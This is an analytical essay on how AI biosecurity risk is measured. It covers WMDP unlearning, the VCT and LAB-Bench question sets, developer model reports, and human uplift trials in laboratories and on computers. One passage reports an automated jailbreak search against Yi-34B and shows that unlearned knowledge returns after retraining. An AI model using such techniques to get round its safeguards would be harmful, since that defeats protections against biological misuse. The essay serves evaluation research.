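In further experiments, the team found that the idea of turning an expert into a novice was wrong. The method worked by making the activations larger, and the direction of the push made no difference. The team replaced *h* with a random direction, got the same results, and renamed the method RMU. So the training probably does something closer to scrambling the model's handling of a topic than to deleting facts about it. It also isn't very precise. On the released set of questions, Yi-34B's score on the college biology part of MMLU fell only from 88.9% to 84.0%, but its score on introductory virology fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, slightly worse than guessing.

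WMDP worked well for comparing unlearning methods. The team also tried three existing methods on the smaller model, Zephyr-7B, whose biology score started at 65.5%. The best of the three lowered it to 45.2%, while CUT lowered it to 29.3% and did less damage to general knowledge. Because the model and the questions were the same each time, the gap is evidence about the methods, even if nobody knows exactly how the questions relate to weapons.

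Li and colleagues did not apply unlearning to chemistry. They thought the chemistry questions were useful for measurement, but weren't sure that removing the knowledge would justify the harm to a model's general abilities. According to TIME, they also left it out because dangerous chemistry is harder to separate from ordinary chemistry and because they judged that it could do less damage. After they removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Yi-34B, its chemistry score fell only from 58.6% to 55.4%. A model unlearned this way therefore keeps most of whatever the chemistry questions measure.

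### The 122 withheld questions

When the experts removed sensitive biology questions from WMDP, they may have left a test that no longer measured hazardous knowledge. To check, Li and colleagues kept 122 of the questions they had judged too sensitive to publish and gave them to Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B before and after unlearning. Each time, both models did about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones. The team concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

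This is useful evidence, because the public questions could easily have missed what the withheld ones measured. But there isn't much of it. Testing two models before and after unlearning gives four comparisons, two with high scores and two near chance, and the revised paper reports only Zephyr-7B. With 122 questions, luck alone can move a score by about eight percentage points either way, so "similar" covers a fairly wide range. Both models were small by the standards of the time. Since all 122 questions were about biology, the check doesn't cover the 408 chemistry questions.

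The larger gap is between answering questions of any kind and doing laboratory work. This experiment shows only that models with lower scores on one set of multiple-choice questions also score lower on another set from the same project. Li and colleagues cite it when they write that models with lower scores are less capable of malicious use, but no one tested either model on a practical task.

To test the stronger claim, the team could have given one group the original Yi-34B, a second the unlearned version and a third only the internet, and then compared their work on a harmless laboratory task. Such a trial might well have been uninformative in early 2024. Given the RAND and OpenAI studies, even the original model would probably have given people no measurable help, leaving no uplift for unlearning to remove. So timing partly explains the lack of a laboratory check, and the case for one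 grew as models improved.

### Low scores, high scores and Bayes' rule

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to put the facts together into the steps that a weapon would require. Wang made much the same point to TIME. A year later, Ho and Berg wrote that poor results were a good sign of minimal added risk, while good results were "highly ambiguous".

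Strictly speaking, a high score is *some* evidence of danger as long as harmless models get one less often. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after new evidence, shows how much. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, that a dangerous model scores high 99% of the time, and that a harmless one does so 30% of the time. Then

P(dangerous | high score) = (0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 0.27

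Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Of those 100, 99 score high and 1 scores low. Of the 900 harmless models, 270 score high and 630 score low. A low score therefore reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 1 in 631, or about 0.2%, which is very reassuring. A high score raises that chance to 27%, which would justify a closer look but not much more.

If models in general get better at biology, so that 98% of harmless ones score high, then 882 of the 900 harmless models will score high and only 18 will score low.

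| Harmless models that score high | Risk before the test | Risk after a low score | Risk after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0.2% | 27% |
| 98% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

A high score is now almost uninformative, since the risk is about 10% with or without it. A low score is also less reassuring than before, because so few harmless models score low that the one dangerous model that does makes up a larger share of the low scorers. If a high score is supposed to trigger expert red-teaming, nearly every model will now need it, and the question set no longer saves the experts any time.

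GPT-4 answered 82% of the biology questions correctly in March 2024, but studies with human participants had not shown that it helped would-be bioterrorists more than the internet did. TIME, citing recent research, went too far in reporting that it was no more useful to them than the internet, because the studies were too small to rule out a modest effect. Still, a high score without demonstrated danger makes it doubtful that scores can be used to compare how dangerous models are, as Wang hoped. On this reading, the difference between 30% and 80% is meaningful, but there is very little to learn from the difference between 76% and 82% about which model is more dangerous.

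### When a low score might mislead

In the example, how reassuring a low score is depends heavily on the assumption that 99% of dangerous models score high. If only 80% did, 20 of the 100 dangerous models would score low, along with the same 630 harmless ones. The chance that a low-scoring model is dangerous would then be about 3%, roughly twenty times higher than under the 99% assumption. No one has measured how often dangerous models score high, and a dangerous model could score low in at least two ways.

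Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told TIME that it is easy to test whether a model can answer questions, but that this may not show whether unlearning has really removed the information. Li and colleagues had tried to check this by training a simple classifier to identify the right answers from the unlearned models' activations, and it did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automatic search for strings of text that would jailbreak Yi-34B. The search succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. The search used just one prompt on biology and one on cybersecurity, so it is more of a demonstration than a measurement.

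When the team put another small model through unlearning and then trained it again on the cybersecurity texts, its score recovered. The Center for AI Safety's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, a newsletter from the week of the release, says the method therefore doesn't reduce the risk from open models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can apply unlearning as the last step before people use it, but anyone with a copy of an open model can undo the unlearning. Yet Wang told TIME that he hoped WMDP would become one of the main benchmarks for open-source developers. A low score for an open model that has been through unlearning describes the model only as released, and an attacker can retrain it. Li and colleagues warn that using only WMDP could give "a false sense of model safety after unlearning".

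O'Brien and colleagues tried to fix this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text from which they had filtered documents about the dangerous topics. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards could. This makes a low score much more trustworthy. However, the researchers took their list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents that the WMDP team had collected for unlearning, including papers the questions were based on, and then used the questions to measure the result. Their filter may therefore work less well on dangerous topics that WMDP leaves out.

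The other way is to give the model the information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge when it was in the prompt, where a search tool would put it. WMDP normally tests a model without a search tool, so it measures what the model can recall. A model that recalls little but understands what it reads could get a low score and still help someone who lets it search.

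## 2024 to mid-2025: how question sets spread through model reports

WMDP mostly tests what a model can recall. Two question sets published within about a year of its release come closer to laboratory work. FutureHouse, a research lab that builds AI tools for biologists, released LAB-Bench in 2024, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. By June 2025 these three sets were the most common biological tests in developers' model reports.

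### What LAB-Bench and VCT ask

LAB-Bench tests whether a model would make a useful research assistant. Its public version has 1,967 multiple-choice questions in eight groups, according to the counts on its *LAB-Bench* page in Inspect Evals, the British government's library of tests. The largest group has 600 questions about reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. Others cover figures, tables, databases and the scientific literature. The smallest has 33 questions on cloning, each of which would probably take a trained molecular biologist more than ten minutes.

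ProtocolQA, with 108 questions, is the group closest to laboratory work. FutureHouse took published protocols, inserted an error into each, and asked which correction would make the procedure work. Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble the ones people make in the lab. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

Developers use LAB-Bench to assess capabilities as well as danger, although FutureHouse did not design it to measure danger. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, includes one LAB-Bench task in its capabilities chapter and a LAB-Bench subset in its section on biological risk. A high score is a good result in the capabilities chapter but a possible warning in the risk section.

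VCT is narrower and much harder. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed them without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. A typical question is about what went wrong in an experiment or what to do next. SecureBio left out general molecular biology, and also a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

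| | WMDP (biology) | LAB-Bench (public version) | VCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,273 | 1,967 | 322 |
| Subject | Knowledge close to weapons work | General research tasks in biology | Troubleshooting virology experiments |
| Main purpose | Unlearning research and estimating hazardous knowledge | Measuring usefulness to researchers | Measuring practical help with dual-use methods |
| Usual format | Pick one of four answers | Pick one answer, or say there is too little information | Pick every correct statement and no wrong one |

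SecureBio also gave expert virologists questions that matched their own declared specialties, and they averaged 22.1%. That sounds terrible, but the format is harsh, because one wrong judgement about one statement loses the whole question. Suppose, for illustration, that every question had five statements and that an expert judged each correctly with probability *p*, independently of the rest. Then

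score = *p*⁵

An expert who judged 74% of the statements correctly would score 0.74⁵, or about 22%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, which on the same assumptions means it judged about 85% correctly. Statements within a question are not actually independent, so these figures are rough. Still, a model can score twice as high as the experts without being close to twice as good at virology.

SecureBio's explanation is that each answer represents what a few virologists agreed on, and that individual experts are worse at finding this consensus than it had expected. Models are trained on text that contains traces of many specialists' experience, and they seem to be good at finding the consensus. After the test, SecureBio asked some participants whether a model that matched them on such questions would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none was using a model at work,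 so there was little everyday experience at that point to check the scores against.

### What eight developers had reported by June 2025

Ho and Berg counted the biological tests in the latest model reports of eight developers. They classed a test as a benchmark if it consisted of closed questions that a machine could mark.

| Developer and model | Biological tests | Benchmarks among them | Share |
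|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 | 80% |

The most common benchmarks were VCT and parts of LAB-Bench and WMDP. Meta mentioned red-teaming for its Llama 4 models but gave no details. The other four developers, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published nothing on whether they had tested their models for biological risk, although xAI had named four tests it had looked at in a draft framework.

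These percentages rest on very few tests. If OpenAI had described one more exercise with experts, its share would have fallen to 40%. Ho and Berg also counted Anthropic's four LAB-Bench tasks as a single test, and counting them separately would raise Anthropic's share to 7 of 13, or 54%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported the same number of benchmarks, but their shares differ because Anthropic described six other tests and Google DeepMind described one. A high share can therefore mean that a developer reported few other tests, not that it used question sets unusually heavily.

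Developers beyond these three also adopted the published sets. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which xAI names VCT, WMDP and BioLP-bench, which tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, report four automated tests of biology and chemistry, all from published sets: WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench. They also report a review in which outside specialists scored the model's answers to 120 other prompts.

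### Why reuse paid

A safety team with a new model and a few weeks until its release needs working code before it can run any tests. Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had each been keeping their own versions of the same tests, which duplicated work and led to fewer tests than people wanted. The British institute opened its shared library in 2024 to fix this, and a team can now run WMDP or LAB-Bench from it with a few commands. The library probably matters more to small teams and outside researchers, because a large developer has engineers who could write the code themselves.

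After that, testing each additional model takes very little work. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, which has a single author, tested 27 models on eight question sets, while RAND's human study had covered only two models.

A developer that adopts WMDP or VCT also avoids a review for sensitive content, because it can rely on the one the set's creators have already done. Anyone who writes new questions about dangerous biology has to decide who may safely see them, which can delay a finished test. The Frontier Model Forum, through its AI Safety Fund, paid for both VCT and a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. When it announced them, VCT was already available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, while the bacterial set was still awaiting a hazard review.

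Sharing through the Forum gave VCT a further advantage. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks models' scores, says it uses VCT because the test is "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", a phrase from Anthropic's system card. This is a small example of increasing returns. Developers' use of VCT gave outsiders a reason to track it, and outside attention gives the next developer another reason to report a score.

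Published question sets help readers mainly by letting them compare models. Ho and Berg note that, apart from scores on saturated public benchmarks, people rarely know how one company's model does on another company's test. Developers can use such comparisons to argue that a model is safe. Krishna and colleagues report that Nova Premier scored 84% on WMDP biology and 66% on WMDP chemistry, which they describe as within the usual range for leading models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) similarly compares CWM with other open models. CWM scored 17.7% on BioLP-bench, while the best of the others scored 25.0%. The argument is reasonable, since a model that knows no more than its rivals probably adds little new risk. But it doesn't establish that the rivals are safe, and it works only if they have scores on the same questions.

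### Scores that look comparable and aren't

Developers often ran the same question set differently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three included some version of VCT, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind used an early variant with slightly different questions and asked for a single correct answer instead of all the correct statements.

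The easier format hid a difference between models. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on VCT, which suggests no progress. SecureBio later tested both in its recommended format and found 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. OpenAI had released its report before SecureBio published that recommendation. A reader who compared o3's 59% with the experts' 22.1% would have overestimated the model's lead, because the experts had taken the harder version.

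BioLP-bench scores also differ between reports. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) gives a score of 34% for OpenAI's o4-mini in April, against an expert average of 38%. Three months later, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported 45.1% for o4-mini on the same test, which would put it above the expert average. Another model grades the answers to BioLP-bench, so a different grader or different settings could explain the gap.

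The field's first reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025), covered question sets. It lists 28 items that a model report should include, such as the number of questions, how people scored on them, and what score would rule out a dangerous ability. It also provides a template and a way to grade each item. The first version was limited to benchmarks, partly to keep it easy to use and partly because the team had limited time. Red-teaming and uplift studies raise further issues, and the paper discusses uplift studies only briefly, in an appendix.

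STREAM came out two months after Ho and Berg's survey, so it can't explain how the question sets had spread by then. It could reinforce their use, since it gives developers a checklist for reporting a benchmark but no equally detailed one for a trial. But it also makes careless use of benchmarks easier to spot. When Reed and colleagues applied it to the three reports from that spring, OpenAI's entry on ProtocolQA met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, while no benchmark in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19. None of the reports included an example question or specified what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, even though benchmarks are the easiest kind of test to describe.

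### How fast the sets saturated

A model's score means more beside an expert's. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* uses this formula to put different tests on one scale:

progress beyond experts = (model score − expert score) / (1 − expert score)

The result is 0 if the model matches the experts and 100% if it answers everything correctly. Applying the formula to the best-known scores from April 2025 gives:

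| Question set | Model | Model's score | Experts' score | Progress beyond experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | o1 | about 87% | 60% | 68% |
| VCT | o3 | 43.8% | 22.1% | 28% |
| ProtocolQA | o3 | 78% | 79% | −5% |
| BioLP-bench | o4-mini | 34% | 38% | −6% |

The scores come from SecureBio for VCT and from AI Frontiers for the rest.

WMDP had a problem from the start, because GPT-4 already scored far above the experts' 60% when the set came out. VCT is much harder, but it was also published after the leading models had passed the experts. SecureBio tested older models and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, fourteen months before VCT, outscored the median virologist.

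A model can beat the expert baseline on a test without saturating it. In its report on Claude 4, Anthropic called VCT saturated because the model had exceeded the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8% and errors in the answer key were unlikely to account for the rest. Later results support them, as VCT could still separate models a year after its release. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and outperformed every expert who had taken the test.

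When a model outscores experts, its developer loses the simplest argument for safety, which is that a model worse than a specialist probably can't offer specialist help. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared it only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the same results, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three, though on VCT the experts had again taken the harder version. Readers of the original report could see that Gemini was improving, but not that its results on these tests were mostly no longer reassuring.

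Saturation takes away the ability to rank models as well, and WMDP had nearly reached that point by 2025.

The question sets remained useful for longer with weaker models. Nova Premier scored 48% on ProtocolQA, compared with 79% for experts, and CWM scored 17.7% on BioLP-bench, compared with 38% for experts. These low scores are some evidence that the models would be poor laboratory advisers, so a developer some way behind the leaders could sensibly keep using tests that were no longer useful to Anthropic or OpenAI.

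Developers can also make an old set harder. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI describes a version of ProtocolQA in which the model has to write its own answer. OpenAI compares the model's score with 54%, the score of experts at the 80th percentile. It also blocks websites where a browsing model could find the original protocol. These changes make the test more realistic, but the scores are no longer comparable with those of developers who use the multiple-choice version.

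### No single set took over

VCT gained ground without much difficulty, which suggests that developers were not locked in to WMDP. Fifteen months after WMDP's release, Ho and Berg judged VCT substantially more informative about real biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, largely because it targets tacit knowledge. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all cited SecureBio's tests in model cards or risk frameworks. Both work for SecureBio, which licenses its tests to several developers, so they have an interest in its success, but the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do cite VCT.

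Developers that adopted VCT rarely dropped other tests. Google DeepMind and xAI used it with WMDP, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives VCT scores alongside scores on a newer SecureBio question set about human pathogens.

AI testing more generally is also fragmented. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied 139 model releases by eleven developers in 2025. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. Even the most popular, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

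This is only indirect evidence about biosecurity. Baack and colleagues looked at launch announcements, which advertise a model's strengths, and left out model cards, where most biological risk results appear. A few tests could also dominate even if many others are rarely used. They also found some signs of inertia. In July 2025, FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular general test, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the test's mentions came after that warning. Developers can evidently keep using a flawed test that others also use, even in a field where they often switch tests.

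### One question set, or the question format

Not all of the reasons for reusing a question set tie a developer to the one it started with. To see which do, we can compare what the developer would lose by switching to another question set with what it would lose by switching to a laboratory trial.

| Benefit of reuse | After a change to another question set | After a change to a laboratory trial |
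|---|---|---|
| Working code | Most of it still works | It is little help |
| Low cost for each extra model | Stays low | Rises sharply |
| A finished review of sensitive content | The new set's authors do it once | Each new study needs its own |
| Scores for other models | Anyone with the questions can produce them | Each model needs new participants |
| A reporting checklist | Still applies | STREAM's first version doesn't cover trials |

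AI tests differ most from Arthur's model in the fourth row. In his model, a newcomer has no earlier adopters to build on. A new question set can make up for that, because its authors can run it on last year's models as well as this year's. VCT came out with scores going back more than a year. SecureBio has since put results for nine companies' models on a public dashboard, using identical settings for each. As long as the older models are still available, an established set's history of scores gives it little advantage over a better rival.

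The newer tests also suggest that the habit of relying on question sets is broader than any one set. *LABBench2* (2026) presents a harder successor to LAB-Bench, in which models write open answers and often have to find or read a document first. Scores drop by 26% to 46%, depending on the model. SecureBio's three newer sets cover molecular biology, very rare expert knowledge, and the human pathogens that specialists consider most open to misuse. Unlike WMDP, these sets are not public, so SecureBio has moved towards closed evaluations but still uses questions and answers.

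As questions become harder and more dangerous, models may refuse to answer them. In SecureBio's results on the human pathogen set, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Both outscored GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, but those questions may not have been representative. GPT-5.5 refused no questions on VCT. Models will always be easier to compare on a set they all answer than on one close enough to real misuse that some refuse.

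Some recent tests do not use the question format. Mueller and Donoughe describe tasks in which a model works as an agent, using biology software to design a sequence or writing instructions for a laboratory robot. These tasks are closer to action than any exam, but like WMDP, they are easy to repeat because the tester can give them to another model without recruiting anyone. Testing without human participants is therefore a stronger candidate for lock-in than the question format.

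Much of that format's advantage is its low cost, which in Arthur's terms is part of the base value rather than the bonus from earlier adopters. The shared code, the sharing through the Forum and the reporting standard depend on earlier use, but people could build equivalents for human trials: a common protocol, a shared pool of trained participants and a checklist for reporting results. A new trial still would not come with results for earlier models, because testing last year's model would mean recruiting another group of novices and running the trial again.

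## 2025 and 2026: what trials with people found

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading AI models of the time. Access to the models made no clear difference to how many people finished. In another study, much the same models more than tripled the share of hard biology questions that novices answered correctly on a computer. The two results are compatible, and together they are probably the best evidence so far of how well question-set scores predict what people can do.

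### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the laboratory trial, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned, 77 to a group with models and 76 to a group without. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

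The model group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. Active Site had picked the models for their scores on VCT, ProtocolQA and a set of cloning questions, so the trial is close to a direct test of whether those scores carry over to the laboratory.

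Participants had five tasks. In the three core ones, they had to keep human cells alive through several generations, assemble pieces of DNA into a small ring called a plasmid, and use cells to produce a virus that can't reproduce by itself. They got an objective for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

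| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the researchers had named in advance. The counts were four of 77 people in one group and five of 76 in the other. The p-value was 0.759, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

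As in RAND's study, results seem to have depended heavily on the individual. In the internet-only group, about nine people produced the virus and about 14 finished the cloning. Five people did both, but fewer than two would have been expected to if success at one task were unrelated to success at the other.

The models look better on the smaller measures. The difference in cell culture just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), though it was one comparison among many. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But the steps come in sequence, and someone who never starts a task fails every step in it, so a few extra people starting a task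 can put a group ahead on every step.

Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI assistance multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices would complete a task without AI, a 1.42-fold increase would raise that to about 14%. The best guess is a modest benefit, but AI assistance might have done some harm or more than doubled the success rate. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves a bit less trust than the main result.

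### Too few people finished

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. At those rates, 75 people in each group would have given the study 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the difference if it was real. So few people finished that the power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing was only about 36%.

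The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For the internet-only group, this gives

odds = 0.066 / 0.934 ≈ 0.071

If models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect nearly two times in three. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17.5%, the trial would still have missed the effect about one time in four. Two more finishers in the model group would have put that group ahead. The trial is therefore good evidence against the very large effect its designers had planned for, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

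Other people had expected a large effect too. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median forecast of completing all core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
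|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Parry and colleagues note that the virologists did worst. That is true of the completion rates they forecast, but the ratio in their forecasts was the closest to the actual one. They seem to have erred mainly by greatly overestimating how often novices would finish, with or without a model.

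Before seeing the result, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. This small change seems about right for a trial that found less than people expected but couldn't rule out a moderate effect.

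### Ten people at Los Alamos

A smaller trial suggested the opposite. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology tried to get bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1. Three of the five with o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

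If o1 had made no difference, its users would still have led by at least that much about one time in four by chance. Second attempts added one success to each group, bringing the totals to four against two, although the paper reports the second total as three. Specialists helped volunteers who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

The trial's observations are more useful than its numbers. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and its instructions often included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model didn't have this problem, but its answers were so long that people lost time reading them.

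### Novices on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on questions from eight existing tests, including VCT and LAB-Bench. They worked for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had a scientific or technical background and could program, did the long computing tasks, usually one each.

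Novices with models answered just over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for those without, an increase of about 3.4-fold. The headline figure of "4.16 times as accurate" is an odds ratio, which overstates this increase. The effect is still large, and the odds ratio's confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 makes chance a very unlikely explanation.

On VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, compared with 22.2% for expert virologists who used the internet. On SecureBio's human pathogen set, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, and experts scored 31.0%. Experts outscored novices with models only on the molecular biology set, by 32.5% to 25.3%.

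Novices with models often scored lower than the models did alone. The best model working alone scored 49.2% on that molecular biology set, nearly twice as much as novices with models, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, where novices with models scored 42.2%. A novice who had pasted in each question and copied the answer would have done better than most of the novices did. The novices did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, the general test with the disputed answers, but some participants had found its questions online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early.

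In a long virology task, the model group scored slightly lower than the internet-only group, 53.4% against 58.2%. Every participant got the scientific paper that described the method. Zhang and colleagues think the models could help less because the task became one of reading rather than finding information. That is plausible, but they also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help.

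### Why these results can all be true

Participants in the Active Site study and the study by Zhang and colleagues used many of the same models, so the models explain little of the difference in results. The choice of what to grade explains much more. A question set grades only the answer, which a model can supply in full. Laboratory work requires further steps after the answer, and a novice may not be able to tell whether the answer is good. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise describes the evidence of uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed.

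In the cloning task, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials asked for the right ones, but only 12 then finished the task. These figures, from Active Site's records, suggested that participants lacked hands-on skill rather than good advice. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that many of the 56 had requested several sets of materials and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 people used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked.

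This splits the success rate into two parts:

12/77 = 29/77 × 12/29, or about 16% = 38% × 41%

The first factor is the share of people who had a workable plan, and the second is the share of those who carried it out. If all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable plan, and 41% had carried it out, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the group. This estimate is generous, since the people who found a workable plan were probably more capable than the others. But it means that much of the failure happened during planning, which was done on a screen and takes no manual skill.

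That complicates the usual explanation of the gap, in which models know the theory and novices lack tacit knowledge. Cell culture depends heavily on manual and visual skill, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Cloning includes a planning step that models should be good at, but they often gave wrong advice on it, even though Active Site had used cloning questions to choose the models. Part of the gap may come from who writes the question. Experts include the relevant details in the right terms, while novices may leave out an important one. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do.

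### Trials of written plans

Anthropic has run several trials of plan writing, a task between answering a question and doing an experiment. In its 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute, one group had basic internet resources and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed scheme. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in Anthropic's trials of this period as notable and say it contributed to the stricter safety level the company gave the model.

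Anthropic later tested people with more training, asking participants with PhD-level biology to write protocols for reconstructing a virus. Those who had Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In 2026, Anthropic ran a similar virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, in which people with the model averaged 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those without it.

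The second result is a ratio of only 1.73, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the newer model helped less, because a ratio depends on how well people do without help. Someone who already gets 0.37 of the marks can't improve by a factor of more than 2.7, however good the model is. Counting serious errors avoids this problem. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures per protocol with that model, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, which illustrates how noisy such trials are.

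Nobody in the virology trial produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios, reviewers found no plan that both drew heavily on the model and seemed likely to succeed. The models clearly raised scores, but the plans still contained errors that would probably have made them fail. In early 2024, OpenAI found no significant gain in written planning, even for experts using an unrestricted GPT-4. The tasks were different, but the increase in the models' effect since then is probably real.

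These trials have the same weakness as Zhang and colleagues' study, because participants still produce only text. A model can write much of a plan, and the plan earns credit whether or not the participant could carry it out. Four critical failures may also be easier to correct than to avoid if an experiment shows where the plan went wrong, but a written trial can't test this.

### Do question sets overstate the danger, or do trials understate it?

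Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between scores and laboratory results, and they lead to different conclusions about risk. One is that the question sets overstate how useful models are to novices. Experts write the questions and can tell a good answer from a bad one, which beginners often can't. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group became less confident that models were helping, while the internet-only group became more confident that models would have helped.

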